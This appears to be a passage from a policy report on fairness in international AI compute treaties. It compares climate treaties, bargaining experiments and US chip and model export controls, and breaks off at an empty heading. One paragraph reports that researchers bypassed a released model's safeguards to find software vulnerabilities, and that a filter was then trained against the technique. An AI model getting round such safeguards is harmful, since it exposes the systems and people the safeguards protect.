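The baselines also favour the later groups. According to the amendment's text as published by the UK government (2024), a rich state may add 15% of its baseline for an older class of refrigerants to its HFC baseline, while a developing state may add 65%. A later baseline also gives a state a reason to use more HFCs before its limit takes effect. India's baseline period ends this month, and every extra tonne it used in the past three years raises its future ceiling.

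The parties named the ten states in the last group instead of applying a numerical test. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are among the richest countries in the world per person, yet they have the latest deadlines. Their need for air conditioning probably doesn't explain this, because the amendment has a separate exemption for high temperatures. The late deadlines were probably a concession to get India and the Gulf states to agree. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica reported, but Iran, Iraq and Qatar, which are among the ten, had not.

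### Kyoto exempted poorer states, and rich ones complained

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging about 5% below 1990 emissions in 2008–12. The United States had a target of a 7% cut and Canada 6%. China, India and all other developing countries had no targets. A list from 1992 determined which countries had targets, with no rule for moving a country on or off it, so Singapore stayed exempt however rich it became.

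The US Senate objected before negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol had finished. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. The senators opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries also accepted commitments "within the same compliance period". They also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world.

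A limit that only slowed the growth of China's emissions could have satisfied the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which did not demand equal cuts. The Senate has also accepted later deadlines for poorer countries, approving the Montreal Protocol 83–0 in 1988 and the Kigali Amendment 69–27 in 2022. Senators seem to have objected more to an open-ended exemption than to a delay. But cost could also explain the difference. American chemical companies supported both ozone agreements and had substitutes to sell, while cutting carbon dioxide threatened coal, oil and much of heavy industry. In 2022 the Senate declared, by 96–0, that China is not a developing country, although China still has that status under the Montreal Protocol.

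The exemption became harder to defend as the exempt countries grew. China's carbon dioxide emissions roughly tripled between 1997 and 2012 and passed America's in about 2006. World emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto had no means of responding to China's industrial growth, though it did not cause that growth.

Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that the treaty did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China, and that staying would cost Canada about C$14 billion. Canada's emissions were well above its target, so it would have had to buy credits from other countries. Because leaving saved so much money, Canada's exit is weak evidence that it resented the unequal obligations.

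Japan and Russia refused new targets for the second period, 2013–20. The amendment that created that period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

Kyoto did send some money to poorer countries. Companies in rich countries could buy credits from projects that reduced emissions in developing ones, including projects that destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. Some Chinese and Indian factories could earn more from destroying the by-product than from selling the refrigerant, so they had a reason to produce more of both. The Montreal Fund's payments are less likely to create this incentive because they cover the cost of stopping, though a factory may still exaggerate that cost. HFC-23 remains a problem, and KT Press reported that atmospheric measurements do not match the emissions countries declare.

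### Paris let every state choose

The Paris Agreement abandoned Kyoto's two lists of countries. Every party must submit a climate pledge every five years and report its progress under common rules, with some flexibility for states that lack the capacity. Each party chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Rich states must still provide finance.

The change brought in the countries that Kyoto had exempted. In 2025, China pledged its first absolute cut, of 7–10% below its peak by 2035. Of the agreement's 194 parties, 167 had submitted new pledges by 18 November 2026, according to a draft decision in the UN climate secretariat's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Many missed the February 2025 deadline, and just 57 had submitted a pledge by that September, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Only 140 parties have filed a first progress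 report.

The pledges are weak. They would reduce emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, while the UN's most ambitious pathway requires 45%, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Full implementation would still lead to about 2.6°C of warming, above the agreed goal of well below 2°C. The UN draft contrasts this with projections of more than 4°C before Paris, but cheaper solar power accounts for some of the improvement, and the officials who wrote the draft had an interest in calling the agreement a success. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that overall progress has stalled for five years.

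Self-chosen targets did not end complaints about fairness either. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The Trump administration argues that the international system puts unfair burdens on Americans, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). In 2017 Trump compared the American promise with China's, complaining that China could keep increasing its emissions for years. The objection cannot be to a target that other states imposed, because the United States had set its own and could have weakened it.

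No state other than the United States has left the Paris Agreement. But the second US withdrawal worsened the outlook, and American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70% of the increase among all countries whose emissions grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The agreement survived because it requires so little that the remaining members gain almost nothing by leaving.

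### Four features of easier terms

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared end point | Yes, no CFCs | No | A common temperature goal, but no common national target |
| Objective test for easier terms | Mostly, 0.3 kg per person | No, a fixed list | No, each state decides |
| Expiry date for easier terms | Yes, for each substance | No | No, but states must renew their pledges |
| Compensation | Agreed extra costs | Credits for individual projects, and some aid | Finance goals not tied to the cost of each state's target |

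Rich states probably accepted the Montreal Protocol's unequal timetables mainly because the extra time had an expiry date, so they knew when their competitors would face the same ban. The payments mattered more to poorer states. An objective test for which countries get easier terms may matter less than it seems, since the parties dropped it for the last Kigali group and most states ratified anyway. Even with a test, it also remains unsettled when a country should stop counting as a developing one.

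Compensation under the Paris Agreement is larger but much less reliable. Rich states have agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. Yet according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), developing countries will need an estimated $305 billion a year by then for adaptation alone. They received about $30 billion in international public money for it in 2024, the same article reports. The climate conference that ended in Türkiye on 22 November set a timetable for reviewing finance but no new sum, according to Libnanews' *COP31* (2026).

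### CFCs were an easier problem

Montreal succeeded partly because of circumstances outside its design. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers. An American government analysis in 1988 estimated that the treaty's benefits to the United States were more than a hundred times its costs, so the country had good reason to act even if others did not. By contrast, carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, farms and steelworks in every country, and replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs.

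HFCs offer a rough test of whether treaty design matters, because both the Kyoto Protocol and the Kigali Amendment cover them. Kyoto put no limit on developing countries' use of HFCs, while most of those countries have accepted a limit under Kigali. Since the gases are the same, this suggests that the design mattered. However, better substitutes had appeared by the time Kigali was adopted in 2016, and the Fund and its national offices already existed, which may also explain the difference.

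AI chips resemble CFCs in that few companies make them. But developers have no other way to produce a model as capable as one from a frontier training run. The money at stake is also much greater. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, put the gap between the industries at roughly thirtyfold. He also compared a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock market value, which overstates the gap because market size and company value measure different things. All the money the Multilateral Fund has approved since 1991 would buy about 140,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

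Payments for inspection equipment would be easy to calculate, as they are for a new refrigerator factory. But nobody could agree on the incremental cost to a state of not training a model, because nobody would know what the model could have done.

### One late violation may be enough

Letting poorer states phase out CFCs later did limited harm to the ozone layer because the damage depended on the total amount of gas released. Suppose rich states used 85 tonnes of CFCs a year and poorer states used 15. If the rich states stopped at once and the poorer states continued at the same rate for ten years, the delay would add 150 tonnes, equal to eighteen months of the world's earlier use, and the ozone layer would recover somewhat later.

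A compute limit may not work like that. If the aim is to ensure that nobody builds an uncontrollable system, a single model could defeat it, even if its developer complied later. In the earlier example, Birch needs 579 days to complete a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so even a two-year delay would give it enough time. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where nobody knows how far away the edge is. A state allowed to comply later could cause a catastrophe that also harms every other state.

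*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly recommends that a treaty include restrictions from its first stage, because AI development is fast and exponential. States could begin with a 1985 ozone convention that committed them only to research and cooperation because ozone damage was slow and roughly linear.

If the main fear is misuse of widely available models, the case against delays is weaker, because each additional model adds to the danger much as each tonne of CFCs did. A delay might also be acceptable for duties other than the ban. A state with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could reasonably have longer to install monitoring equipment. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it could match that run's result in 322 days with the methods available after two years, and in 36 days with those available after four.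 The extra time would therefore have to be short, or the number of chips a state could have and still qualify for it would have to fall.

That number would also have to be a national total, even though a per-person limit seems fairer. Montreal's per-person rule allowed India, with about 800 million people in the late 1980s, to use 240,000 tonnes a year, not far below American use. This did little harm because India's actual use was tiny. A similar allowance for chips would let the most populous states build enough computing power to break the agreement's limit, while a small state with a few data centres might exceed its allowance.

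The Montreal Protocol's link between money and duties is the hardest part to copy. If rich states underfund the ozone treaty, poorer states may phase out HFCs late, and the world will be slightly warmer. If missed payments suspended a ban on frontier training, a state could build the forbidden model. Poorer states would still need protection against broken promises, which richer states could provide by depositing the money in advance.

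## Do people and leaders reject unequal deals that would benefit them?

In experiments, many people regularly turn down money when they are offered only a small share of the total. If a rival got better terms, a government might similarly refuse a compute treaty, even one that would make it safer. The ozone treaty's payments rest on a different assumption, that a state will accept a duty if it is no worse off as a result.

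### Turning down free money

The standard experiment is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum such as $100 and offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if not, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more.

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. The 16% rejection rate understates how readily people refuse a bad deal, because most of the offers were fairly generous. According to *Social preferences across different populations* (2017), most responders reject offers of 20% or less. If the total is $100, a responder who rejects a 20% offer gives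 up $20 to stop a stranger from getting $80.

When the players are anonymous and meet only once, the responder cannot get a better offer later by refusing. A refusal is therefore better evidence of resentment than a diplomat's complaint, though some players may be following a habit from ordinary life, where a reputation for refusing bad deals is useful. The proposers' generosity is harder to interpret because they may just fear a refusal.

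The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple model of such behaviour in 1999. A player who comes off worse values a deal at:

own gain − α × (other player's gain − own gain)

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind. If α is one third, an offer of $20 out of $100 is worth 20 − 60/3 = 0, so the player refuses anything lower.

People differ a great deal in how unequal a deal they will accept. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) compared 15 societies, from American undergraduates to Amazonian, Arctic and African hunter-gatherers, and found that behaviour varied markedly. Oosterbeek and colleagues found regional differences among responders but not among proposers. A negotiator could therefore be wrong to assume that foreigners will accept the same deals as people at home.

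### Experienced players and higher stakes

Most players in ultimatum games have never negotiated a treaty, but experience does not seem to make people more willing to accept a small share. UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All* describes games with former members of the US House of Representatives, senior government officials and corporate strategists. They accepted low offers less often than students did, and those with the most experience cared most about a fair split. However, they were only dividing a prize in a laboratory, while a minister who refuses a treaty may put a whole country at risk.

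Higher stakes probably make people more tolerant of unequal offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders reject fewer offers when the sum is larger. But responders tend to demand more when the players are dividing a loss instead of a gain, and a limit on compute requires states to give something up.

A treaty also differs from the game in that its largest benefit may go to everyone. Suppose an agreement between Alder and Birch prevents a catastrophe, a benefit worth 80 to each, and also produces commercial benefits worth 20, of which Alder takes 18 and Birch 2. Alder's total is 98 and Birch's is 82. If Birch's α is one third, it values the deal at 82 − 16/3 ≈ 76.7 and accepts easily.

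If Birch's government does not believe in the catastrophe, it sees only 2 for itself and 18 for Alder, so it values the deal at 2 − 16/3 = −3.3 and refuses. A government that fears advanced AI can therefore tolerate terms that a sceptical one would find insulting. Persuading Birch of the danger might do more than raising its share from 2 to 4, which would only bring the deal's value to a sceptical government up to zero (4 − 12/3 = 0).

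### Fair-minded players also use their power

In *Fair is Fair*, Kertzer and Rathbun (2014) tested how people bargain when one side is stronger. Each player first made nine choices about how many points they and a stranger would get. In one, the options were 480 points each; 540 for the player and 280 for the stranger; or 480 for the player and 80 for the stranger. Kertzer and Rathbun classed players who mostly chose the equal split as "prosocial" and the rest as "proself".

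The players then bargained in pairs, in a small version of Powell's commitment problem. The recipient of an offer had the stronger position in the first round, and the proposer had it in later rounds. *Homo Diplomaticus*, by Rathbun, Kertzer and Paradis, describes what appears to be the same game. Its players had 15 matches, and the proposer's chance of winning a costly lottery, the equivalent of a war, rose from 30% to 70% after the first round.

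Both proself and prosocial players became much less generous once they were stronger. Proself proposers cut their offers by 4.1 points on average, and the fair-minded prosocial proposers cut theirs by almost as much, 3.6 points. Players' attitudes made more difference when they were receiving offers. In 1,443 first-round observations, where the recipient was the stronger player, the odds that bargaining failed were about 35% lower if the recipient was prosocial. There was no clear effect in the 520 later observations, where the recipient was weaker.

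These results suggest that fair-minded leaders in Washington or Beijing might make an agreement somewhat easier to reach, but that other states could not rely on those leaders' restraint. The published article, *Fair is Fair* (2015), adds archival research on diplomacy between Britain, France and Germany after the First World War. It concludes that fair-minded negotiators start to behave selfishly if their partners are consistently selfish.

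### Rich and poor players try to avoid a disaster

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiment most like a treaty against a shared danger. In it, 240 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of six. Each student received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it raised less, there was a 50% chance that they would all lose that money.

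A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In some groups, every player paid €2 a round. In others, three "poor" players paid €4 a round, which left them with €28, while three "rich" players paid nothing and kept €40. The rich players represented countries that had grown wealthy by using more than their share of the atmosphere. In half of the groups, players could make non-binding pledges about how much they intended to pay.

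| Groups that reached the target | Equal start | Unequal start |
|---|---|---|
| Without pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seemed to make success less likely, but the samples are small. If inequality made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of at least five successes to two in this direction about 17% of the time. The evidence that pledges helped the unequal groups is somewhat stronger, though still uncertain.

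The players also had to decide what "equal" meant. To reach the target after the unequal start, each pair of one rich and one poor player had to raise another €28. The next table shows three ways to divide that amount. If the players instead paid nothing more and gambled, a rich player would end up with €20 on average and a poor one with €14.

| Principle | Rich player pays | Poor player pays | Rich player's gain over gambling | Poor player's gain over gambling |
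|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments from now on | €14 | €14 | €6 | €0 |
| Equal gains | €17 | €11 | €3 | €3 |
| Equal payments over the whole game | €20 | €8 | €0 | €6 |

The middle row is approximate because players could pay only in steps of €2. A poor player who refused the first arrangement was not necessarily resentful, since it offered no gain over gambling. Tavoni and colleagues' finding that poor players would not make up for rich players' inaction is therefore weaker evidence of resentment than a refusal in the ultimatum game.

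The successful groups came close to the third arrangement, with every player paying about €20 in total. The rich players in those groups gained certainty but hardly any money on average. They also paid more early on, averaging €3.17 in the first round in which they had a choice, compared with €2.06 for rich players in the groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should have paid more in the later rounds.

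A compute treaty that imposed the same ceiling from the day of signing would resemble the first arrangement, because it would ignore the models that leading developers had already trained. If states reacted like these students, an early concession from the leading powers, such as access to those models, might help. But the students knew exactly how much money would prevent the disaster. Because nobody knows how much training compute would cause one, governments could disagree about whether a concession was necessary.

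In another experiment of this kind, Dong (2021), in *Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions*, found that payments to poorer players increased total emission cuts without binding enforcement. The poorer players made most of the cuts, and the richer ones mostly paid for them. This arrangement would not work for chips, because the richest states have most of the hardware to limit. They could pay poorer states not to build large clusters, but they would still have to limit their own.

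### What voters consider a fair share

In a democracy, a leader willing to sign an unequal treaty may still have to defend it to voters. For *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) surveyed 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The agreements varied randomly in the cost to an average household, how costs would be divided between countries, how many countries would take part, who would monitor compliance and what the penalties would be.

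They compared four rules for dividing the costs:

- only rich countries pay
- rich countries pay more than poor ones
- countries pay in proportion to their current emissions
- countries pay in proportion to their past emissions

The rule under which only rich countries paid was the least popular. Charging in proportion to current emissions raised support by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and the other two rules had similar effects. Respondents wanted poorer countries to contribute something but did not insist on equal payments. American senators took a similar position when they accepted later deadlines for poor countries under the ozone treaty but rejected Kyoto's exemption for them.

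Cost mattered more than the rule for sharing it. An agreement that cost 1% of GDP had about 10 points less support than one that cost 0.5%. Bechtel and Scheve estimate that a fairer rule was worth roughly $30 to $40 a month to an American household. Voters might therefore accept a treaty they considered somewhat unfair if it was cheap enough.

Support also rose by 9 points if 80 countries took part instead of 20, and by 15 points if 160 did. Bechtel and Scheve also let respondents play a game in which they could match another person's gift. Those who were more inclined to match gifts were almost twice as sensitive to the number of members, which suggests they saw wide membership as fair, not only effective. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* also finds that support for costly climate policies depends on what other countries do.

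These answers show that people care about fairness, but not what they think is fair. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (Powers, Kertzer and Brooks, 2020) distinguishes equality, where everyone gets the same, from equity, where each gets or pays what it deserves. Americans who care about equity rather than equality are less willing to support involvement abroad when other countries do not pay their fair share. One voter who cares about equity might want the strictest compute limits on the countries with the most chips, while another might think that the country that built the industry deserves to keep its lead.

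People also judge inequality by who benefits from it. *Fair Play?* (2020), a working paper on trade, finds that Americans prefer equal concessions and react most negatively when the United States does worse than its partner. A treaty that favoured the United States might therefore be fairly easy to defend there but much harder in India or China.

Climate and trade surveys are only indirect evidence of how people would view AI treaties, and Bechtel and Scheve point out that the four countries they surveyed are all wealthy democracies. A direct test would show people in the United States, China, India and poorer countries pairs of AI treaties that separately vary the limits on their own country and its main rival. It would also have to distinguish resentment from fear, because a higher limit for a rival is both an insult and a security threat. Researchers could do this by telling some respondents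 that inspectors would prevent the rival from using its extra compute for military purposes.

### Do states resent their rank or want a better price?

Two 2017 books by political scientists treat rank as something states want for its own sake. Steven Ward's *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* is about states, such as Japan between the wars, whose claims to standing seem permanently blocked. Jonathan Renshon argued in *Fighting for Status* that states compare themselves with their peers and are more likely to start conflicts when they receive less recognition than they think they deserve.

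On this view, money is a poor remedy for unequal limits. Suppose a treaty allows Alder 500,000 chips and Birch 100,000. Paying Birch for the difference compensates it for the lost computing power but confirms its lower status. The payment might make the insult worse if Birch's newspapers said that the government had sold the country's equality.

The rival explanation is that leaders complain about unfairness to get more. At a 1929 conference in the Netherlands, the British finance minister, Philip Snowden, objected to Britain's share of German reparations compared with France's. The cabinet had told him to try for more but to report back if he met resistance. As Kertzer and Rathbun recount, he disobeyed, and the prime minister's rebuke was sent unencrypted by mistake, so the whole conference learned of it. Snowden won most of what he wanted. He may well have been indignant, but he was also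 bargaining over a specific sum of money.

Leaders may also reject a deal because they expect voters to resent it, even if they don't resent it themselves. Trager (2024) argues in *A Preference for War* that ideas of fairness and the rhetoric used during a dispute may matter as much as material factors in explaining why some disputes end in war. A leader who depends on public approval may prefer a damaging conflict to a settlement that voters see as unfair.

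The explanations predict different behaviour:

| Test | If the state resents its rank | If the state wants a better price |
|---|---|---|
| Other parties offer more money for the same unequal limit | It continues to refuse | It accepts once the offer is high enough |
| Other parties offer an equal limit that the state has no plans to reach | It will give something up to get it | It sees little value in the change |
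| Other parties make a final offer that is profitable but unequal | It may refuse | It accepts if it believes the offer is final |
| Historians later read the private records | Leaders expressed the same anger in private | Leaders discussed the complaint as a tactic |

The second test is probably the most useful for an AI negotiation, because negotiators can use it to separate rank from material benefit without waiting decades for archives to open. If Birch planned to build only 100,000 chips but would accept stricter inspections in exchange for a formal limit of 500,000, it would probably be concerned about equality. It might still want the higher limit in case its plans changed, so negotiators would have to know whether it had the money and electricity to use the extra allowance.

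None of the tests is decisive on its own, because a state can resent its rank and still want better terms. The two motives can also reinforce each other. If a government tries to win better terms by telling its citizens that a treaty is humiliating, it may later be unable to sign even the improved version. Japan's navy similarly encouraged public anger at its ratio before Japan left the Washington treaty.

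## How have states reacted to unequal access to AI chips and models?

In laboratory experiments, people turn down money to punish an unequal split. The nearest real test of whether states react the same way over AI is US export controls, which have restricted chip sales to some countries since 2022 and briefly cut foreigners off from two of the strongest models in June 2026. The United States imposed these controls without any other state's agreement, so they resemble the Versailles limits on Germany more than the naval ratio that Japan negotiated. They also differ from a compute treaty in restricting what countries can buy rather than what they may train.

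### Three classes of chip buyer

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions set out in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. In practice it created three groups:

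- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members, could import chips fairly freely.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states, faced a national ceiling.
- China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others remained almost completely barred.

Each country in the middle group was capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total for 2025–27. A government could double this cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap, and companies that met strict security standards could apply for much larger allowances of their own. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) described the system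 as metered access.

The rule's ceiling was high for most of the countries it covered. It equals Birch's whole stock in the earlier example, which is enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 58 days and far more than Poland had. Poland and Switzerland still protested. So did the European Commission, which said on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule had split the EU's single market by putting 17 of the 27 member states in the middle group.

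When a state protests a ceiling it is unlikely to reach, this suggests that it cares about its rank. But these countries also had plans to protect. A month later, the European Commission announced a programme of AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, twice the basic national ceiling. Poland would have needed special permission to host one.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the administration also told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Nvidia and Microsoft had also lobbied against the rule because they wanted to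 sell to the countries in the middle group. The ceilings were never enforced, so the protests show only how governments react to the announcement of unequal limits.

### Access by negotiation

Without the rule, each country had to bargain for its own chips. Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, describes the results in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). The United Arab Emirates secured access to 500,000 advanced chips a year, while its basic ceiling under the rule would have been 50,000 over three years. Saudi Arabia got a comparable arrangement as part of a $600 billion investment package. South Korea, which had been in the rule's top group, now faced conditions such as investing in American data centres.

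The Emirati deal was also supposed to include security requirements that would keep Chinese suppliers out. The United Arab Emirates therefore appears to have accepted duties that the United States did not, in exchange for something it wanted more. This is close to an asymmetric bargain, and the Emirates had good reason to be pleased with it. Poorer countries in the same middle group had no comparable investment to offer.

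Bauerle Danzman mainly objects that nobody can rely on terms that depend on one government's discretion. In March 2026, Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain because it would not let American forces use joint bases for strikes on Iran. She argues that allies could reasonably expect similar pressure over chips. The Diffusion Rule openly ranked countries, but under it they at least knew in advance what they could buy.

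### Chip controls on China

The United States first barred exports of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and American officials tightened the limits. Biden's policy was to hold the level of chip China could buy constant while American chips improved, so that the gap would widen.

The H20, which Nvidia introduced in late 2023, has fast memory that makes it good at running models, but it performs only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run lasting 100 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 29,000 H100s or 193,000 H20s. The control therefore restricted training models much more than running them.

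The Trump administration then changed course several times:

- In April 2025, it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales.
- In July, it assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences.
- In August, it agreed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the Treasury 15% of their revenue from such sales.
- In December, it approved sales of the H200 in return for 25%. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory.
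- In January 2026, it replaced the presumption that it would refuse licences for advanced chips with case-by-case review.

Within nine months, the United States lifted much of its restriction on the chips China could buy. But if Bessent's account is right, Chinese firms had ordered few H200s by November 2026.

### Did China build, smuggle or bargain?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of 2022, but *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, concludes that the controls greatly accelerated its effort to build one. Huawei improved its Ascend chips and reportedly worked on software that would let them run programs written for Nvidia's chips. In 2024, the Chinese government also issued energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new installations of Nvidia's H20 chips.

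Chinese production of AI chips remained small by American standards. Rhodium Group reported estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranging from 200,000 chips, the US government's figure, to 700,000 or more. Nvidia had by then shipped over 3.6 million chips of its newest generation, according to the same analysis. These figures are more than a year old, but they show that China turned to its own supply even though it did not yet match the American one.

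The higher estimate depends on Chinese companies evading export controls. Huawei used two little-known design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to obtain the central component of its chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Smugglers also brought finished Nvidia chips into China. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Other Chinese companies rented computing power abroad, which was largely legal until the United States began to restrict it in November 2026.

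Bargaining may have been the most effective response. In April 2025, China added seven rare earths to its export controls, and it later held back licences for rare earths and the magnets made from them, which threatened production at factories around the world. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US had allowed H20 sales to China to resume in exchange for magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate there would be no such trade. The timing supports Lutnick's account, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump a few days before the reversal.

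Each way of responding to unequal access made the others more useful. The Trump administration argued that it should sell better chips to China as Huawei improved, because otherwise Huawei would take the whole Chinese market. Rhodium Group points out that this gave Beijing another reason to support Huawei, since China's progress would push the United States to relax its controls further.

China has been reluctant to buy the H200, even though the deal looks profitable. The United States had already stopped and restarted sales of the H20 within four months, and a government that expected another ban could sensibly pay more for worse chips that nobody abroad could withhold. There is also some evidence that resentment played a part. In July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that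 senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and then discouraged H20 purchases.

The companies seem to have disagreed with the government. Rhodium Group thought Chinese developers had strong commercial reasons to stay with Nvidia, whose software was far easier to use. The smuggling also suggests demand for the chips. Much of the apparent refusal was probably industrial policy that the government imposed on customers who wanted them.

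### The order on Anthropic's models

Until June 2026, the controls dealt mainly with hardware. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. It limited Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

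The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports in response that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

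The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and both were available again the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026).

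Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for government research. It announced no similar commitments to other governments. A US agency could therefore examine a future model before release, while France or Japan would have to rely on that agency's judgment or on whatever access Anthropic chose to give them.

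### Allies objected to being treated like rivals

Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in power, water, health and telecommunications systems. The export-control order took away a tool they needed, but American users lost access too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, therefore argued that the order was not a deliberate attempt to cut Europe off. It argued that officials had a safety concern and used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available.

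The episode comes close to showing how states react to unequal treatment when the loss is equal. For two weeks the order's terms were unequal but its effect was the same everywhere, and foreign politicians still reacted strongly. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) found a backlash from politicians ranging from the French centrist Gabriel Attal to the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* reported that the German MEP Alexandra Geese said the order showed Washington saw Europe "as an enemy, not as a friend and ally".

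The separation is imperfect because foreigners had more reason than Americans to expect the loss to last. Their concern was justified, since the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American.

The allies complained partly because the order treated all foreigners alike, giving a British hospital the same status as a Chinese laboratory. At the G7 summit in France a few days later, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that these partners could use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi also said that democratic nations needed unrestricted access. These leaders were asking for membership of a privileged group, not for equal rules for every state.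 The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme.

Some governments also promised to depend less on American companies. French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on Mistral's models, saying France could not rely on partners "capable of cutting off access". He also said a French firm would replace the American company Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency, although Palantir replied that its contract remained in force. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already called for a coalition of "middle powers" that would share computing resources and use their firms' place in the supply chain as leverage.

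These ambitions predate the order. The European Commission had proposed a package on technological sovereignty earlier in June, and Canada had published a national AI strategy with the same aim, according to IAPP. Lecornu is unlikely to have chosen a new tool for the civil service in only four days. The order strengthened the case for existing plans. It may also have helped smaller foreign developers, since Canada's Cohere reported a "huge" amount of interest after the ban.

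Macron told the Americans that access to their models was in their own interest, because nobody would buy AI that Washington could switch off at any moment. He still asked for the American models, and von der Leyen said Europe should be able to use the best models available. Neither wanted to wait for European developers to catch up.

### What states outside the leading group ask for

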